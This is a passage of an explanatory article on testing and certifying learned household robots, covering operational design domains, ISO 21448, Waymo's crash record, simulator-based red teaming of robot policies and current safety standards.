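Most failures probably fall between this case and full independence. Survey statisticians use the formula *N*/(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) to estimate how many independent trials a clustered sample is equivalent to, where *N* is the total number of tasks, *m* is the number per home, and ρ is the correlation between outcomes in the same home. With a correlation of only 0.01, three million tasks are equivalent to about 10,000 independent ones if they come from 100 homes, and about 273,000 if they come from 3,000. Running the robots longer in the same 100 homes would barely increase the equivalent number, because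 it can never exceed 100/0.01 = 10,000.

The formula is only a rough guide for rare failures, because nobody can measure the correlation accurately until some have happened. The number of tasks also matters, since testing one task in each of 3,000 homes would probably miss a fault that occurs once in 100,000 tasks in any home. The test homes must also resemble those of future customers, but people who volunteer for a robot trial may have tidier homes than most.

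### Stating the conditions and widening them

Safety engineers deal with this problem mainly by limiting where a system operates. They write down the conditions in which it is meant to work, called its operational design domain (ODD). *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) quotes the car industry's standard definition, which includes limits on location, weather, time of day and type of road.

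The first ODD for the tea robot might be flats on one level with dry, hard floors, good lighting, lidded cups and no small children. The developer tests the robot in a sample of such flats, adds checks that stop it from working elsewhere, and starts selling it. After enough safe use, the developer tests carpets, adds them to the ODD, and moves on to another condition.

A narrow ODD makes the statistics easier, because a few thousand flats represent all flats of one kind much better than they represent all homes. It also reduces some hazards and removes others. Using lidded cups reduces spills, and operating only where there are no toddlers removes the risk of scalding one.

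Some humanoids already work under strict limits of this kind. A Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint in July 2026 describes robots from the US company Agility working inside a plexiglas cage in a car-parts factory.

Each time the developer widens the range of conditions the robot must handle, new evidence is needed. If carpets affect only the wheels, the developer can reuse most of the earlier results on gripping cups. But if the robot also tilts on thick carpet and spills the tea, the earlier results on carrying may no longer apply. To reuse earlier results, the developer therefore has to know which parts of the robot's behaviour a new condition will affect.

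The limits also work only if the robot or its owner can tell when the robot is outside them. The robot can use its camera to check for a lid, but a wet floor may look dry. An owner can promise that no small children live in the flat, but a friend may visit with a two-year-old.

### Known and unknown situations

ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, provides a way to organise this work. It deals with hazards from a system in which nothing has broken, such as a camera program that works as designed but fails to recognise an unusual sign. The standard sorts situations by whether the developer knows about them and whether the system handles them safely. For the tea robot, the four groups might include these examples:

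| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A lidded cup on a dry floor | A full open cup, which spills when the robot brakes hard |
| Unknown | A new kind of cup that the robot happens to hold well | A glass table that the robot mistakes for empty space |

The bottom row stands for whatever the developer has not thought of, so a real developer could not fill it in. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) explains that engineers use verification to deal with known unsafe situations and validation to look for unknown ones. Once a tester discovers the problem with glass tables, it becomes a known unsafe situation. The developer can then retrain the policy, add a sensor, or exclude homes with glass tables from the ODD.

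No developer can show that every unsafe situation has been found. Abrecht and colleagues explain that ISO 21448 instead requires evidence that the remaining risk from unknown unsafe situations is acceptable, followed by monitoring during use to check the estimate of that risk and find new risks. The Good-Turing estimate is one way to gauge how much remains unseen.

An unknown situation does not always lead to harm. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of a car that meets a new sign telling drivers to stop. If its network mistakes the sign for another one that also means stop, the car still behaves correctly. Testers therefore have to trace an error through to the robot's movements to tell whether it is dangerous.

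### The difficulty of describing a home

An ODD can leave out conditions that matter. Abrecht and colleagues argue that it can only be a coarse description, because it is practically impossible to determine every relevant property of the world, even for a single road junction. They add that the world changes after the developer writes the description. For example, electric scooters appeared on the roads after researchers had collected many of the datasets used to train detectors, so those detectors would generally classify scooter riders as pedestrians.

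Homes are harder to describe than roads, partly because road authorities build junctions to common standards, while people put furniture wherever they like. Many household hazards also come from combinations of objects, such as a lamp cord caught around a pitcher. An operational design domain (ODD) that permits lamps and pitchers also permits that combination, unless its author thought to exclude it.

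Other conditions concern people and past events, such as a guest's peanut allergy, and the robot can't check these by looking. An ODD precise enough to exclude every hazard would also need nearly the full list of rules that Sinha and colleagues consider infeasible to write.

A developer can avoid the problem by making the operational design domain (ODD) very narrow, but this makes the robot less useful. A robot that carries only lidded cups across an empty floor could be quite safe, but few people would buy it. A broader condition, such as "normal household use", allows more tasks but is so vague that testers can barely use it to decide what to test.

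### Waymo's expansion

Waymo's driverless taxis are the best evidence that a company can widen an ODD safely. Waymo has expanded city by city. According to an El Español report on its plans for new cities, human drivers first map the streets, and specialists then test the cars before any commercial service begins.

CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025) covers the record to September 2025, when Waymo added detailed results for Austin to those for Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. Atlanta followed in the June 2026 update from Waymo (2026). The last three updates compare the taxis with human drivers in the same areas:

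| Driverless miles | Fewer crashes with any injury | Fewer crashes with serious injury or death |
|---|---|---|
| 170 million | 82% | 92% |
| 220 million, to March 2026 | 82% | 94% |
| 271 million, to June 2026 | 82% | 95% |

Each total includes all the earlier miles, so a bad result in a new city might not show in the average. But if the human crash rate stayed the same, the rounded figures mean that the newest 50 million miles had between about 77% and 87% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. Most of those miles may have come from the older cities, so this is weaker evidence about Atlanta.

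El Español reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo and 3.77 for human drivers. The human figure includes an adjustment for crashes not reported to the police, which Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* puts at 32%. Without that adjustment, Waymo's rate would still be around 75% lower than the human rate.

An independent study found broadly similar results. Clubic reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, studied 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 81% fewer injury crashes. In Austin, however, the taxis had 4% more crashes of all kinds than human drivers. This may be chance if the study had few miles from Austin, but a good average doesn't guarantee a good result in every new place.

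The record has other limits. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* notes that it almost never snows in the five areas, and that the comparison leaves out motorways and doesn't adjust for the time of day. Waymo operates in 15 cities, according to Clubic, so the comparison covers only a third of them. Clubic also reports that Waymo still hasn't driven enough miles to report deaths separately, even though it has driven almost as many as Kalra and Paddock's 275 million.

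Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) quotes the insurance institute's president, who says that current data collection isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion. Other critics quoted in the article argue that comparing new cars with the average car on the road mostly measures the benefit of automatic emergency braking. Crash rates also miss some problems. For example, the 2025 power cut in San Francisco left Waymo cars blocking streets inside their operational design domain (ODD).

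Even with these reservations, the record is strong evidence that a learned system can move into new places without losing its safety advantage. A household robot would lack several things that helped Waymo:

- **Maps made in advance.** Waymo can map a street once for thousands of trips. A robot company would have to map every home, and the furniture would move.
- **Common rules.** Lanes, signals and traffic law make other people's behaviour more predictable. There is no equivalent for a kitchen.
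- **A trained person present during testing.** One driver can test a car all over a city, but a supervisor would have to visit thousands of private homes.
- **A human comparison.** Police record crashes, and governments estimate how far people drive. Hospitals record scalds, but nobody counts how many cups of tea people carry safely.
- **Compulsory reporting.** US rules require Waymo to report its crashes to the government, and Infobae notes that these include any physical contact with a person or property. The order doesn't apply to household robots.

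A household robot moves slowly, can be light, and usually has less energy to do damage with than a car. Fewer of its mistakes should be fatal, so it may not need a failure rate as low as a car's.

### Looking for failures before deployment

Developers don't have to wait for dangerous situations to turn up by chance. In red teaming, testers deliberately look for conditions in which a system fails. Trying each condition on a real robot is slow, so Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, tried to predict the failures from edited photographs. Their system, RoboART, works as follows:

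1. Take photographs from the start of ordinary rollouts, and have an image generator change one thing, such as the lighting or the height of the table.
2. Have a vision-language model reject edits that don't match the request.
3. Measure how far the policy's embedding of each edited image is from its nearest neighbours in the training data.
4. Set a threshold that flags the same share of ordinary images as the policy's ordinary failure rate.
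5. Predict that the policy will succeed as often as its edited images stay below the threshold.

If a policy succeeds 65% of the time in ordinary conditions, the threshold flags 35% of ordinary images. If the same threshold flags 80% of the images with a higher table, the predicted success rate with that table is 20%.

Majumdar and colleagues tested a method for predicting how often a robot will succeed when conditions change. They ran two policies for grasping objects under 12 changes, in more than 500 trials on a real robot arm. Predicted and actual success rates differed by an average of 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other. Each actual rate came from only about 20 trials, so some of that difference is chance. The method correctly predicted that changing the table's height would reduce success much more than having a person stand nearby. Changing the height by a few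 centimetres cut success from about 65% to 10%, while the person made little difference.

They then collected about an hour of new demonstrations in each of the three conditions with the worst predictions. After further training, success in those conditions rose two- to sevenfold. It also improved with other lighting and backgrounds, for which they had collected no new demonstrations.

RoboART predicts average success, not harm, and it can't find problems that don't appear in an image. As Majumdar and colleagues point out, making an object heavier without changing how it looks won't change the prediction. RoboART also bases its prediction for a whole rollout on the first images, so it would miss a danger that arises later.

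Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, go further by simulating the robot's whole attempt at a task. They trained Veo, Google DeepMind's video generator, on robot recordings to predict what the robot's four cameras would see after a given series of movements. The policy receives the generated images in place of real camera images, and the movements it chooses are used to generate the next ones. A person then watches the video to judge whether the robot succeeded.

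The researchers compared the predictions with more than 1,600 real trials. They tested their best policy with four kinds of change: a coloured cloth on the table, a small soft toy nearby, a large one, and a new object for the robot to handle. The simulator correctly predicted that new objects would reduce success the most and the toys the least. Predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.86, but the predicted rates were too low.

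The simulator is therefore better for finding a policy's weak points than for estimating how often it will fail. The correlation is also weaker evidence than it appears if it rests on only four averages, because four pairs of unrelated numbers would show a correlation at least that high about 7% of the time by chance.

The safety tests may be more useful. The researchers generated scenes with a hazard that the robot could avoid only by considering both the image and the instruction. The simulated robot touched a person's hand when told "Quick, grab the red block!", and closed a laptop with scissors still inside when told to close it. The real robot did the same when the researchers recreated both scenes with real props.

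### Whether a simulator can reveal what it never learned

A simulator can reveal failures that nobody has seen before. Choromanski and colleagues probably had no recording of their robot closing a laptop on scissors, but Veo had learned what laptops, scissors and closing lids look like from a huge collection of videos, and could combine them. Because Veo's training was much broader than the robot demonstrations, the researchers could use it to test the policy in scenes that were new to the policy.

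Veo is less reliable when the outcome depends on something missing from its training, a weakness Sinha and colleagues warn of in such models. If its training included few videos of a robot braking hard while holding a full mug, it may generate a video in which the tea doesn't spill. Choromanski and colleagues report that objects sometimes appeared from nowhere in their generated videos and that contact with small objects was hard to simulate. The videos lasted only eight seconds, too short to show many household hazards.

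Conventional simulators calculate movement from the laws of physics. They can predict how a mug tips at an angle nobody has tried, but only if an engineer has included the liquid, the friction and the loose lid in the simulation.

Someone also has to think of the scenes to test. Hodge and colleagues partly automate this with language models that run on a laptop. One model writes scenes from a description of the robot and its surroundings, another criticises them, and a simulator runs the results. The program then varies the scenes that caused trouble or tries something different. They report that this found more hazards than simpler methods. It can still miss hazards that the models' training and the description don't lead them to suggest, or that the simulator doesn't represent.

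A failure in simulation gives testers a useful lead to check with props, as Choromanski and colleagues did. Finding no failures is much weaker evidence, because the simulator may leave out the same things the developer overlooked.

Real trials can correct some of a simulator's errors. Suppose a policy succeeds in 60% of 10,000 simulated scenes, and the developer repeats 100 of them with a real robot. Only the real robot succeeds in 20 of these, and only the simulated one in five. The real robot's success rate is therefore 15 percentage points higher in the repeated scenes, and adding this difference to the original 60% gives a corrected estimate of 75%.

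The margin of error is about 9 points, no better than with the 100 real trials alone. The 10,000 simulated scenes would add precision only if the simulator matched reality more often. The correction wouldn't help with a one-in-a-million accident, because 100 real trials would almost certainly not include one.

### Current rules

Existing standards address parts of this problem. ISO 10218, revised in 2025, covers industrial robots and the workplaces around them, including robots that share space with people. It doesn't cover consumer products such as the tea robot.

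ISO 13482 covers personal care robots, including mobile servants. It was first published in 2014, before developers built robots on vision-language-action models. It requires manufacturers to treat wrong decisions by the robot as a hazard and control it, but it gives no method for showing how often a learned policy will make such decisions in homes the robot has never entered.

Two-legged robots pose another problem because they can fall over when they lose power. Mint reports that some now weigh nearly 200 pounds (90 kg), and that an expert panel at the International Organization for Standardization expects to publish a stability standard by mid-2028. Until then, manufacturers are using their own solutions. The German company Neura Robotics says its humanoid will collapse onto itself if it can't recover its balance, and other companies use wheels.

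A new European Union Machinery Regulation, due to apply from January 2027, requires an outside body to assess machine-learning systems with "self-evolving behaviour" that perform safety functions in some machines. This could cover a learned program that detects people and stops the arm. It may not cover the policy that decides where to put the tea if the manufacturer relies on a separate force limit for safety. Such a limit wouldn't stop the robot from putting the cup too close to the table's edge.

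*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that safety standards were lagging behind the technology. A stability standard will help with falls, which engineers can define and test in a laboratory. A standard for contextual hazards will be harder to write because it would have to specify how many homes a developer must test a robot in, how to choose them, and how much remaining risk is acceptable.
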